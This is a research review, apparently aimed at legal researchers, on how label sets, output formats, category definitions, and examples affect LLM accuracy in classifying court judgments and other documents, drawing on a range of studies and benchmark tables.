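If no label is right and there is no "other" option, constrained decoding forces a model to give a wrong answer. Models often choose a wrong label even when they are free to say that none fits. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested this by removing the right answer from the options. When the prompt didn't hint that the right answer might be missing, models failed to point out its absence about half the time on MC-TEST, a set of reading questions they otherwise answer well. On BANK-77, which has a large set of labels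 for bank customers' messages, the closed models tended to pick one of the wrong labels.

GPT-4 was among the models least likely to report that the right answer was missing from the options. It often defended a wrong option, or chose a wrong option while giving the right answer in its explanation. A database that stored only the chosen option would lose that right answer. GPT-4 is now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistake.

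In 2025 models, following a format and recognising that there is no good answer seem to be separate abilities. *FIREBENCH* tests whether models decline at the right times, using difficult questions that they should skip if unsure and questions that the supplied document does not answer. Scores varied widely, from 32.8% to 86.0%, and GPT-4.1, the best model at following formats, scored only 38.6%.

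Adding "Other" to the grammar is not enough to solve this. Blocking "Limited" rescales the probabilities of all the allowed labels in proportion, rather than moving the probability of "Limited" to "Other". If the model gives "Other" 0.05 in the *Tarrow* example and the other listed labels keep their values, "Distinguished" still has the highest probability, at 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. The prompt has to explain when "Other" applies, so that the model gives it more probability before any labels are blocked.

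It also helps to have a separate label for each reason for not choosing one of the listed treatments. "No treatment" would mean the court only mentioned the precedent, "Other treatment" would mean it did something the list does not cover, and "Unclear" would mean the passage is not enough to decide. A single "none" label would combine these cases, even though a lawyer would respond differently to each.

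Models can overuse an escape option such as "Other". In contract review, the compressed Qwen3 8B wrongly answered "no related clause" far more often than the stronger models did. Alexander and de Vries left an "abstain" category out of their test because they expected prompted models to handle it poorly. A project should therefore report precision and recall for "Other", as for any other label, and someone should read the passages that receive it. If many of those passages describe the same treatment, the list needs a label for it.

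### Do format demands make the answers worse?

Researchers have reported since 2024 that models do worse on reasoning tasks when they must answer in a set format. Much of the later work blamed constrained decoding, in which software blocks output that would break the format, because it changes the model's probabilities. *The Format Tax* argues that asking for the format causes most of the decline, even without constrained decoding.

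Lee and colleagues compared free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. For the reasoning tasks, they gave the same format instructions with and without blocking, which separates the effect of the instructions from the effect of blocking. They gave credit for correct answers even when the format was broken.

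| Six open models, average over three reasoning tasks | Accuracy | Valid format |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free text | 61.5% | not applicable |
| Format request only | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format request and blocking | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The format request accounts for 4.2 points of the loss and blocking for another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also looked at each combination of model, task and format separately, and 36 of the 39 with a statistically significant effect showed it with the request alone. Adding examples and a full description of the format to the prompt did not remove most of the loss.

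Asking for a format probably turns some right answers into wrong ones by changing how much the model writes before it answers. Structured answers were shorter than free-text ones in 71% of comparisons, and right answers most often became wrong where the length changed the most, in either direction. All the formats had a reasoning field before the answer field, so putting an explanation first doesn't fully solve the problem.

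The loss largely disappears in newer closed models. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better with a format request than without one, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Blocking was also harmless for the three newer models in JSON, but in XML it cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". These outputs were valid XML, so a format check would not detect that the answer was missing.

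Other researchers doubt that the effect is real in many cases. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) used causal analysis to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the instructions. Simple comparisons suggested that structured output sometimes helped GPT-4o and sometimes hurt it, but the causal analysis found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The GPT-4o result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results, since they found the consistent losses in open models and GPT-4o is closed.

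Both of these studies focus on reasoning problems, and extraction may be different. *Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on finding names in text and interpreting spoken requests. Switching between JSON, XML and simple key-value pairs changed F1 by 2 to 46 points. Unreadable answers may explain part of the 46-point swing, which is larger than a subtle change in reasoning would usually cause.

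For extraction, the format also includes how the model marks the words it has found, whether by copying them, giving their character positions or inserting tags around them. Knap and colleagues, citing Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro's *Lost in Formatting* (2026), say that the best choice varies between models and datasets. They also cite evidence that tagging tends to favour precision, while selecting spans tends to favour recall. A due diligence team that worries most about omissions might therefore prefer spans, though it would need to test this on its own contracts.

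None of these experiments tested a list of legal labels. Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction than on reasoning problems. They also warn against applying their results to rules that affect what counts as a correct answer rather than how it is formatted. A closed label set is such a rule, because blocking "Limited" changes the content of the answer. So their finding that blocking does little harm applies to the JSON around a label but not necessarily to the choice of label.

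The legal results of Knap and colleagues suggest that set formats work well for explicit facts. For driving despite a ban, they asked fixed questions with closed categories or exact formats, and gpt-5.6-terra reached a kappa above 0.9 with the gold labels on seven of the eleven fields. With the same set-up, kappa was 0.08 on further traffic violations, where the main difficulty was noticing them. Agreement was higher than for drunk driving on most fields, but the two tasks also differed in offence, questions and annotation method, so the format may not be the cause.

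### Reasoning first, formatting second

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy mostly recovers if the model works out its answer before formatting it. They tested this in two ways on the six open models. In the first, the model answered in free text, and a second request converted that answer into the required format. In the second, the model wrote hidden reasoning before a single formatted answer.

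Using two separate requests significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 but worsened it in 11, and it did not restore quality on writing tasks. The two-request method is safer, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. That is hard to justify for copying a date, or for a newer closed model that performs just as well with the format. It makes more sense for a label that requires interpretation and an open model, which a law firm might run on its own computers to keep documents confidential.

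*FIREBENCH* compared three pairs of models with and without reasoning, and the reasoning version followed formats less well every time. The gap was about one point for GPT-5.1 and two for Kimi K2, but 26 points for Qwen3 235B. Constrained decoding is still useful in the second request, when the model has already produced an answer and only needs to convert it to the required format.

That conversion can reintroduce the problem with *Tarrow*. If the free-text answer is that the court "limited" the precedent, a second request restricted to the five labels will turn that answer into one of them. The second request should return "Other treatment" when the answer matches none of the definitions, and the database should keep the free-text answer so that a lawyer can compare the two.

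## Do better descriptions of the categories reduce errors?

Better descriptions reduce errors when they give the model a rule it could not have guessed from the label's name. Definitions that only spell out the name's ordinary meaning barely help, and they make some models less accurate. In most tests with fixed gold labels, good descriptions added a few percentage points. The largest gain, 18 points on Slovak criminal judgments, comes from a study in which the gold labels changed along with the instructions, so better descriptions probably explain only part of that gain.

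### Definitions from a dictionary and definitions from the files

The cleanest comparison uses RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, memo, invoice and budget. The pages come from internal files that US tobacco companies disclosed in litigation. Researchers have used the set since 2015 to test document classification, but its creators never defined the categories.

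Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, worked out definitions by reading 1,000 pages from each category. Several categories were broader than their names suggest. "Presentation" includes press releases, for example, and "resume" includes business cards. Cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because they made up 8.8% of the budget pages but only 3.8% of the invoice pages, a rule they could not have taken from dictionary definitions.

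They then gave four language models the text of each page with one of three prompts. The first listed only the category names. The second added dictionary definitions, such as an estimate of expected income and expense for "budget". The third described what the annotators had put in each category, so "budget" covered accounting reports, campaign contribution requests, cheques and cheque stubs. Everything else stayed the same, including the 38,377 test pages and their gold labels.

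| Model | Names only | Dictionary definitions | Definitions based on the files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 67.8% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 55.1% | 54.6% |

The definitions based on the files removed 19% of Llama 4 Maverick's errors and 17% of gpt-oss-20b's. Dictionary definitions made no measurable difference to either model, and the margin of error rules out a gain of even half a point. The improvement therefore came from information about where the annotators had put particular kinds of document, not from the longer prompt.

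The other two models benefited less. Qwen gained 1.3 points with the definitions based on the files and lost 3.7 with the dictionary definitions. Mistral 7B did best with category names alone, which fits Halterman and Keith's finding that one-sentence definitions made Mistral 7B less accurate on political texts. All four models date from 2023 to 2025, and stronger current models may make better use of definitions.

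The advantage largely disappeared when Larson and Leach repeated the test on 1,001 pages from other sources, sorted into the same 16 categories. Compared with category names alone, the definitions based on the tobacco files changed accuracy by +0.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick, −1.1 for gpt-oss-20b, −1.8 for Mistral and −3.8 for Qwen. Because the sample is small, only Qwen's loss is statistically significant on its own. The pattern makes sense because the rule that a cheque stub is a budget, for example, describes how somebody filed tobacco documents and has little to do with budgets in general.

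A legal project that scores its model against someone else's labels is in the same position. Definitions drawn from KeyCite's practice should bring a model closer to KeyCite's labels, but they could take it further from Shepard's. Researchers who create their own labels have no earlier practice to work out. They decide what belongs in each category and use the description to pass that decision on to the model.

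Most of the errors remained even with the useful definitions. RoBERTa, an older model trained on 320,000 of the pages, reached 92.5% from the text. The better definitions closed only about a quarter of the gap between it and Llama 4 Maverick. Part of RoBERTa's lead comes from flaws in the data, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages. By Larson and Leach's count, about 10.5% of the gold labels are also wrong, and a model trained on such labels learns to repeat the mistakes.

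The definitions could also have been better. The prompt lists quotations and estimates under "invoice", but the audit's final criteria put them under "budget". Those criteria also put handwritten letters under "handwritten", a priority rule that the prompt leaves out. Better definitions could not have prevented some errors, because the models received only a transcript of each page. On the pages from other sources, another model recognised 22% of the handwritten pages from a transcript and 80% from the image.

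### Stating the missing conventions

Unstated conventions seem to be a common problem beyond RVL-CDIP. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* replaced the model in each of 24 published papers with Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option. The prompts quoted the papers' label definitions, except where the original model had received only the label names. Jev scored below the original method on 34 of 46 test sets. The study attributed 18 of those lower scores mainly to an unstated convention.

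One of the 18 is LegalSeg, a set of Indian judgments in which each sentence has one of seven labels, such as the facts, a party's arguments or the court's reasoning. Jev's F1 was 52.0 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for a model trained on the labels. The convention is easier to see in a set of hateful social media posts, where annotators used "Incitement to Violence" even for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. The label is correct for 150 of the test posts, but Jev applied it literally and gave it to only 85.

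If missing conventions cause these errors, adding them to the prompt should help. The study tested this by adding 65 sentences, each stating a convention, to the original questions. The sentences came from questions that an automatic search had improved using labelled training examples. Adding them raised the average score by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). In both versions, the researchers had first adjusted Jev's answers to how common each label was, so the gain does not come from Jev learning which labels to favour.

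Better descriptions of the categories reduce errors, but only slightly. The improved questions scored 14.4 points higher than the originals, but they also had rewritten options and sometimes labelled examples, and Jev's answers were fed into a small statistical model. Deleting the convention sentences from the improved questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant and not clearly worse than deleting the same amount of other text.

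Stating the conventions may have recovered so little for several reasons. The diagnosis may have attributed too many test sets to convention problems, since it counted a test set whenever Jev systematically confused labels that the guidelines separate only by convention. The 65 sentences may also have captured only some of the conventions. They added more than nine points to two versions of a question about the opinions in tweets, but only six of the 20 question sets showed a statistically significant gain. Earlier tests of whether models follow definitions also found that a model can receive a rule and still follow the label's name. None of the test sets in this experiment contained legal text, so the gain on LegalSeg could be larger or smaller.

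The wording of a convention may matter as much as whether the prompt includes it. One task was to decide the order of two events in a news story. The original question quoted the annotators' official rule to choose a specific order only when 80% confident that the writer intended it, and otherwise to answer "vague". The improved question replaced this rule with a description of each answer, such as one event ending before the other began. The score rose from 54.4 to 62.4, but adjusting for label frequencies had already raised the original question's score to 59.4, so the new wording can account for at most about three points. A model can probably check a description of events against the text more easily than apply a rule about its own confidence.

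Software can also rewrite the descriptions. In *PARSE*, Shrimal, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a language model revise the field definitions used to extract facts from customer conversations and web pages. The new definitions raised accuracy by 0.8 to 7.8 points across five models from 2024 and 2025. But more than half of the changes reorganised the fields, and only about a third improved the descriptions. In every comparison, checking the answers and retrying raised accuracy more than the new definitions did.

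### An early legal test: GPT-4 on statutory terms

One legal experiment shows how a better definition can raise a score mainly by moving errors from one label to another. *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, a model now long out of date, on 256 sentences from US court opinions. Each sentence used one of five terms from a statute, such as "digital musical recording". GPT-4 had to rate how much the sentence would help a lawyer explain the term: high value, certain value, potential value or no value. Its prompt contained nearly the same several-page instructions that the human annotators had used.

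GPT-4 gave "certain value" to many sentences that deserved only "potential value". The original definition of "certain value" covered sentences that supported even "modest or quite vague" conclusions about the term. When GPT-4 had to explain its labels, it justified one by pointing out that the sentence mentioned a convention on cybercrime. Savelka and colleagues therefore narrowed the definition to sentences that elaborate on the term's meaning implicitly. They repeated the test with GPT-4 labelling one sentence at a time and then with dozens of sentences in each request.

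| | One at a time, old definition | One at a time, new definition | Batches, old definition | Batches, new definition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The gold labels did not change, so this is a fairer test than one in which they do. But the nine-point gain in accuracy overstates the improvement. "Potential value" is the right label for 160 of the 256 sentences and "certain value" for only 46, so almost any change that made GPT-4 use "certain value" less often would have raised accuracy. A program that always answered "potential value" would have scored 62.5%, more than GPT-4 did with either definition. The chance-corrected alpha rose by only 0.02, and precision fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

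With the new definition, GPT-4 used "certain value" too rarely instead of too often. Savelka and colleagues also tested it on the same 256 sentences where they had found the problem, so the gain on new sentences could well be smaller.

The form of the request affected GPT-4's answers more than the definition did. With the old definition, labelling sentences in batches lowered alpha against the gold labels from 0.51 to 0.42. Savelka and colleagues also compared GPT-4's answers across different forms of the request. Alpha was 0.78 when the only difference was whether GPT-4 had to explain its label, 0.58 between single sentences and batches, and 0.36 between single sentences without explanations and batches with short coded explanations. The new definition gave similar figures of 0.83, 0.55 and 0.37. These results are weak evidence about current models, but they are still a reason to keep the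 rest of the request identical when comparing two definitions.

### New instructions for Slovak drink-driving judgments

Knap and colleagues tested a much newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, on 200 descriptions of drink-driving from Slovak criminal judgments. Legal researchers wrote a first set of instructions, and two law students used them to label each description. The researchers then used the students' and the model's answers to revise the definitions, categories and extraction rules, and the students labelled again.

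With the revised instructions, the share of the model's values that matched the gold labels rose from 52% to 70%, and the share of passages it located correctly rose from 55% to 64%. The table gives the results for the seven fields with fixed categories.

| Field | Students' kappa, before | Students' kappa, after | Model accuracy, before | Model accuracy, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Substance used | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
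| Type of road | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Licence status | −0.03 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Refused testing | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Measuring method | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Vehicle type | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Reason for the police check | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the labels for the substance, the type of road and the driver's licence, with the substance labels improving most. Under the original instructions, the two students chose the same substance in 71% of cases, while the model matched the gold label in only 40%. The students probably shared an understanding of the field that was missing from the original instructions. Accuracy had little room to improve on facts that the judgment states outright, such as the date of the offence, which the model located correctly in 96% of descriptions with the original instructions and in 98.5%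 with the new ones.

The revision did not reduce disagreement about the reason for the police check, and the students still disagreed on about 40% of the descriptions. In a typical difficult case, the police stop a driver who is swerving across the road. The officers may have suspected drunkenness, but swerving can also be a traffic violation, and both are allowed labels. Knap and colleagues conclude that the category needs a more explicit decision rule. For example, the instructions could specify that swerving counts as suspected intoxication unless the judgment names a traffic rule that the driver broke.

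The students agreed much more about this field after the revision, but the model got slightly worse. If the new wording had settled the question, the model should have improved too. The students had more practice by then and may have developed a shared habit that nobody wrote down.

### Rules about what the model may infer

The instructions also have to specify what to infer when a judgment doesn't mention a fact, as the driver's licence example at the start showed. Most descriptions of drink-driving are about the drinking, and a court may have no reason to mention the licence.

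The field for refused tests has the same difficulty. If a judgment reports a breath test result and mentions no refusal, the driver probably cooperated, but the text does not say so. The instructions need a rule such as "If there is a breath result and no mention of a refusal, answer no." Even this rule is incomplete, because a driver can take a breath test and then refuse a blood test. The students' kappa on this field was 0.29 after the revision, the lowest of the seven fields.

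How to label a fact that the judgment doesn't mention depends on how the researcher will use the data. Someone who wants to know how many drunk drivers had no valid licence would undercount them by labelling the licence "valid" whenever the judgment doesn't mention it, because some courts may have left the fact out. Labelling these cases "unknown" shows that the information is missing, but leaves fewer usable cases. Either rule can work, as long as the annotators and the model follow the same one.

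### Why repeated runs agree without being right

When the instructions leave a gap, a model tends to fill it the same way each time. For licence status, kappa was 0.90 between two runs of gpt-5.6-terra but 0.51 between the model and the gold labels. For the type of road, the figures were 0.88 and 0.69. They were almost equal only for the substance (0.86 and 0.84), where the revised instructions worked well.

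A model's runs can agree with each other far more often than they match the gold labels, as an invented example shows. Suppose the gold label for 100 swerving drivers is "suspected intoxication", but in each run the model has a 90% chance of answering "traffic violation" and a 10% chance of giving the right answer. Two runs then agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, although the model is right in only 10%. Repeating a run therefore measures how random the answers are, but cannot detect a misreading that the model repeats.

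Comparing different models is more informative, because they may interpret incomplete instructions differently. Kappa between gpt-5.6-terra and the older GPT-5 was 0.41 for licence status and 0.20 for the reason for the police check. Low agreement is a reason to reread the instructions for that field, although one model may simply have made more mistakes.

### What the driving-ban judgments add

Knap and colleagues applied what they had learned to 200 descriptions of driving despite a ban, asking the fixed questions described in the previous section. They used only one version of these instructions, so the model's good results on most fields cannot show how rewriting the instructions would change its performance.

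The students' kappa on the type of vehicle was only 0.35, while kappa between the model and the gold labels was 0.88. The students disagreed because they handled partly anonymised sentences differently, even where the vehicle was still named, and not because the category was hard. One line in the instructions about anonymised text could probably fix this. Low agreement between people can therefore come from a small gap in the instructions, and it does not always mean that a model will label poorly.

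### Did the new instructions cause the 18-point gain?

Knap and colleagues write only that the revision "was associated with" higher accuracy. Their caution is justified because they compared the answers under each set of instructions with gold labels made under the same set. The gold labels therefore changed along with the instructions, and more consistent gold labels can raise a model's score even if the model does not improve.

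Suppose a field has two possible labels and the model gives the truly right one in 80% of descriptions, both before and after the revision. If 30% of the original gold labels were wrong and 10% of the new ones are, the earlier formula for flawed gold labels gives a measured accuracy that rises from

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$$

to

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

That is a 12-point gain with no change to the model. The real share of wrong gold labels is unknown, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

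The improvement may have other explanations. The students had practised, which Knap and colleagues acknowledge may have increased their agreement. The revision also changed the categories, and a field with fewer or broader categories is easier to label correctly. Finally, the researchers measured the improvement on the same 200 descriptions whose results had guided the revision, so the new rules may fit those descriptions unusually well.

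Even so, the new instructions probably helped. Cleaner gold labels alone are unlikely to explain the model's rise from 40% to 92% for the substance, because the students had already agreed in 71% of cases. Better agreement between students also did not always raise the model's score, for example on the reason for the police check.

The researchers could separate these effects by scoring both sets of model answers against both sets of gold labels, after matching any categories that had changed. If the old answers scored much better against the new gold labels, the change in labels would explain much of the gain. If the new answers scored better than the old ones against the same gold labels, that improvement would be due to the instructions. Until someone does this, the tests with fixed gold labels are a better guide to how much a new description can help, and their gains were much smaller.

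### Effects on each type of error

Descriptions help most when a model chooses a plausible but wrong label because the prompt leaves out a labelling convention. For example, the ordinary meaning of "budget" doesn't cover cheque stubs, so a model is unlikely to put one in that category unless the prompt includes the rule. But descriptions can also make a model less likely to reject a document that fits no category. Larson and Leach tested this by adding a "none of the above" option and giving the models 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the 16 categories. The table shows the share that each model rejected.

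| Model | Names only | Dictionary definitions | Definitions based on the files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.2% | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.2% | 64.2% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 20.1% | 8.3% |

The definitions based on the files made Qwen and Mistral accept more documents that did not belong, possibly because a longer list of contents gives such a document more chances to match something. Dictionary definitions produced the most rejections for all four models. This does not show that they work better, because Larson and Leach did not measure how often the models rejected documents that did belong. The dictionary definitions may have made the models more likely to reject any document.

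Adding definitions had a mixed effect on how often models invented labels. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b invented none in this test. Mistral invented a label, such as "legal_document", for 8.4% of the documents when given only the category names, 4.4% with definitions based on the files and 11.7% with dictionary definitions. For Qwen, both kinds of definition cut the rate from 5.0% to about 2.5%. Fewer invented labels may not be an improvement here, because "legal_document" may describe a stray court filing better than any of the 16 allowed labels. Larson and Leach counted invented labels as rejections.

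Adding descriptions did not reduce the number of answers with unreadable formatting. Mistral's share of these answers rose from 3.6% with category names only to 4.4% with the definitions based on the files and 7.5% with the dictionary definitions. The other three models gave almost none with any prompt.

Describing near-miss labels separately often leaves the hard cases undecided. In RVL-CDIP, a typical letter has a letterhead and opens with "Dear", and a typical memo has "TO" and "FROM" headings. A page with features of both fits both descriptions. Larson and Leach found that 31% of the pages originally labelled "letter" had a wrong or doubtful label, and most of those they could relabel were memos. In their own criteria, they describe the boundary as frequently unclear. Similarly, a definition of "traffic violation" will not help with the swerving driver unless the instructions also include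 a priority rule, like the rules for confused pairs in an earlier section. Narrowing one label without such a rule can just move the errors to a similar label, as happened with GPT-4.

There is little evidence that descriptions reduce omissions. The driving-ban instructions explicitly called for further traffic violations, but the model and the students still often missed them, as earlier sections reported. The model can use a description to label a violation only after finding it.

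## Do examples, more of the document, or the text of the law help?

Examples, surrounding text and the text of the law can all improve a model's labels, but adding more of them often doesn't. In two 2026 studies of court decisions, a fixed set of examples lowered accuracy for most models. Examples helped much more when software chose ones that resembled the new passage. A whole judgment contains more cases and outcomes that the model can confuse with the right one. The text of the law is most useful when it comes with the definitions and neighbouring provisions needed to understand it, and finding those can be the hardest part.

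### Fixed examples on Ukrainian court decisions

Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, tested seven models, none of them GPT, Claude or Gemini models, on 273 court decisions. Each model read the full text of each decision and labelled the type of case (civil, criminal, commercial or administrative) and the outcome, first with instructions alone and then with instructions and three labelled examples.

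| Model | Case type, no examples | Case type, examples | Outcome, no examples | Outcome, examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.9% | 92.7% | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 83.2% |
| Nova Pro | 98.2% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.4% | 98.5% | 93.8% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.6% | 94.9% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.2% | 95.2% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
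| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 96.0% | 89.7% | 81.0% |

Examples made four of the seven models less accurate at labelling the type of case. Llama 4 Maverick went from 3 wrong labels to 20. Four models also got worse at labelling outcomes, but only Nemotron and Mistral got worse at both. Examples may therefore lower a model's accuracy on one label but not on another. On a third task, listing the legal provisions that each decision cites, examples changed F1 by no more than 0.005.

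The outcome scores with examples are worse than they look, because 230 of the 273 decisions are labeled "granted". A program that always answered "granted" would score 84.2%, which is higher than the scores of three of the models with examples.

Nemotron's drop may be exaggerated. Ovcharov used Nemotron, presumably without examples, to decide 68 gold outcome labels on which a rule-based program and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had disagreed. That could have inflated Nemotron's score without examples, but it can't explain Qwen3 235B's 26-point drop.

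### How examples can favour the labels they show

An example can make a model more likely to give the same label again. The model may also treat the mix of labels in the examples as a guide to how common each one is. The US case-law sentences in *LAMUS* show how much this could matter. Of its 647 test sentences, 401 are facts and only 92 are analysis, but its sets of examples show each of five categories once. For a sentence with wording $x$, the odds of the two labels are

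$$\frac{P(\text{Fact}\mid x)}{P(\text{Analysis}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{Fact})}{P(x\mid \text{Analysis})} \times \frac{P(\text{Fact})}{P(\text{Analysis})}$$

Suppose the wording is twice as typical of analysis as of fact. With the true shares of the two labels, the odds are 1/2 × 401/92, or about 2.2 to 1, in favour of "Fact". If the model instead assumes the labels are equally common, as they are in the examples, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "Analysis".

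Ovcharov tested whether the mix of labels explained the losses on Ukrainian outcomes. The original examples came from the rarer outcomes, so Ovcharov gave the two worst-affected models five new ones in roughly natural proportions, four "granted" and one "denied". Accuracy did not recover, with Nemotron scoring 80.2% and Qwen3 235B 67.4%. The new prompt had no examples of the other two outcomes, "left without consideration" and "closed", but that cannot explain most of Qwen's 89 errors, because only 28 decisions have those labels.

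Ovcharov's preferred explanation is that Ukrainian grammar gives words many forms, so a few examples might narrow the range of wording that the model connects with a label. The evidence for this is thin. Translating the instructions into English raised Qwen's accuracy with examples from 49.1% to 60.1%, but longer instructions in Ukrainian also raised it. The study also gives two different scores for Qwen with examples and the original prompt, 67.8% in the main results and 49.1% in this comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Accuracy also doesn't separate wrong labels from unreadable answers, and the examples may have changed how Qwen wrote its answers.

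### Examples and reasoning on US case law

*LAMUS* compared three prompts on sentences from Texas criminal cases. The first defined the six labels, the second added labelled examples, and the third required a justification and a confidence score with each label.

| Model | Definitions only | With examples | With justifications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SaulLM-54B | 67.4% | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 45.8% | 75.9% |
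| law-LLM | 60.1% | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 56.1% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| SaulLM-7B | 52.1% | 21.6% | 38.0% |

Examples lowered the accuracy of all five models. With examples, only SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored above 62.0%, the accuracy of always answering "Fact".

A sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5.41% with every prompt. That is 35 of the 647 sentences, which is also the number of sentences with the gold label "Other". Most likely, the software could not read Gemini's answers and stored "Other" every time. The LAMUS researchers also partly blame parsing problems, so the score is almost no evidence of how well Gemini labels sentences.

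The prompt's layout seems to have mattered more than the examples. With five examples, Llama 3 8B scored 50.5% in one layout and 65.1% in another. Without examples, it scored 65.4% and 67.2% in those layouts. In the better layout, adding up to 40 examples lowered its score by only one or two points, which may be chance, but adding 100 lowered it by 13. The proposed explanation is that the examples described generic legal situations, while the test sentences came from Texas criminal courts. That is plausible, but the examples also had the wrong mix of labels, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two problems.

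The third prompt raised Llama's accuracy by about 10 points and lowered law-LLM's by 31. According to the LAMUS researchers, step-by-step reasoning helps only models that are large enough. However, their published prompt has the model give the label before the justification. A model generates text in order, so the justification cannot change the label before it, although it could influence the labels of later sentences. The prompt also leaves out the definitions included in the other two prompts. Llama's gain may therefore come more from the new layout than from reasoning.

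The format experiments by Lee and colleagues provide better evidence for reasoning, since hidden reasoning before the answer often improved accuracy. Many newer models reason before answering by default, so asking them to reason step by step should help less than it did for Llama 3.

The labelled sentences were more useful as training data than as examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B reached 85.3% after the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,585 of them.

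### Examples chosen for each passage

Fixed examples are unlikely to resemble the passage the model has to label. In the precedent study by Demir and Canbaz, three random examples lowered accuracy in most comparisons. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) chose new examples for every passage. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, convert paragraphs of US state data breach laws into structured records of details such as who must act, under what conditions, and which other provisions apply.

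GPT-4o first tagged the new paragraph, for example as a definition or an exemption. Software then searched paragraphs that one of the researchers had already converted by hand, found those that shared the most tags with the new paragraph, and picked the three of these with the most similar wording.

| | Unmatched examples | Matched examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Recall | 67.4% | 88.7% |
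| Paragraphs fully correct in at least one of three attempts | 38.0% | 62.1% |

Recall rose by 21 points while precision barely changed, so the matched examples probably helped mainly by reducing omissions. There is little evidence that label descriptions reduce omissions.

The laws in this test all deal with the same subject, so the software could usually find a similar paragraph, which might not be possible in a project on varied judgments. Singhal and Breaux describe the unmatched examples as random in one place and as chosen by keyword in another, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If GPT-4o gives the new paragraph the wrong tag, the software retrieves the wrong examples, and the researchers suspect that this caused some of the remaining errors.

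For the sentence "We decline to extend *Tarrow* to leases", a good matched set would include examples of courts refusing to extend a precedent and examples of courts distinguishing one on its facts. Together, these would show the boundary between the two labels. Singhal and Breaux did not test choices between near-miss labels, so it is unclear whether this would work.

### Finding the overruled case in a long opinion

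More of the document can supply a missing fact, but it also gives the model more wrong answers to choose from. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* tested five models from 2025 on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier case. The models received the full text of the later case, including any concurring and dissenting opinions, with a median length of about 17,600 words.

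The researchers asked three questions about each pair:

1. Which case or cases did the later decision overrule?
2. Did the later case overrule the earlier one? The right answer is always "true".
3. Did the earlier case overrule the later one? The right answer is always "false".

For the second and third questions, the model could also answer "unknown".

| Model | Naming the overruled case | Confirming the overruling | Rejecting the reverse |
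|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

An answer to the first question counted as right only if it named every overruled case. One answer named only one of the two cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled, so it was wrong.

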